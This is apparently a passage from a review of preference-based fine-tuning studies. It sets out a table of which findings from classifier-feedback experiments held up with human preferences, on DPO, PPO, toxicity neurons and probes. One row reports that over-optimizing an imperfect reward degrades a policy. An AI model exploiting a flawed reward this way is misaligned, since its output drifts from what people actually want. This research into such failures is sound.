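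Some of the most informative studies use the same method with both classifier and human feedback. Ziegler and colleagues did this with simulated and human labellers, and Rafailov and colleagues did it with film reviews, summaries and dialogue. In both studies, the basic method also worked with human feedback, but some more specific conclusions from the classifier experiment did not hold.

The table sorts the main findings by what happened when researchers tested them beyond the original narrow task.

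| Finding from a narrow task | Evidence from broader tasks or human preferences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A policy can learn from choices without access to the reward behind them | People preferred the trained policy in 88% of excerpts after 5,000 human choices | Held |
| DPO can train a policy without a separate reward model | It worked on human-labelled summaries and dialogue | Held |
| Too much optimization of an imperfect reward can make a policy worse | Preference-trained reward models show the same rise and fall | Held |
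| A more accurate scorer doesn't necessarily produce a better policy | A large gain on RewardBench was followed by a slightly worse chat model | Held in one comparison |
| A high review-sentiment score means that people will find a story happy | People favoured the human-trained policy 77% to 23% | Did not hold, though the definitions and kinds of text also differed |
| Learning a sentiment reward takes 20,000 to 60,000 choices | 5,000 human choices worked about as well as 20,000 | Did not hold, though the measures differed |
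| Labels collected before training are sufficient | Fresh labels made no clear difference for sentiment but won 64% to 36% on Reddit summaries | Did not hold beyond the style tasks |
| DPO achieves a better balance of reward and KL divergence than PPO | PPO did better in most later tests of chat, safety and code | Did not hold as a general ranking |
| DPO reduces toxicity mainly by quieting toxic neurons | These neurons explained 2% to 24% of the effect in four models | Did not hold, even with the same artificial pairs |
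| Fine-tuning leaves unwanted neurons almost unchanged | The three neuron studies used only classifier-based feedback | Untested with human preferences |
| Probes can recover the detailed values of a reward | The test with human preferences asked only for a good-or-bad label | Untested at the same level of detail |
| Inverse reinforcement learning can recover a toxicity reward | The experiments covered only toxicity | Untested with human preferences |
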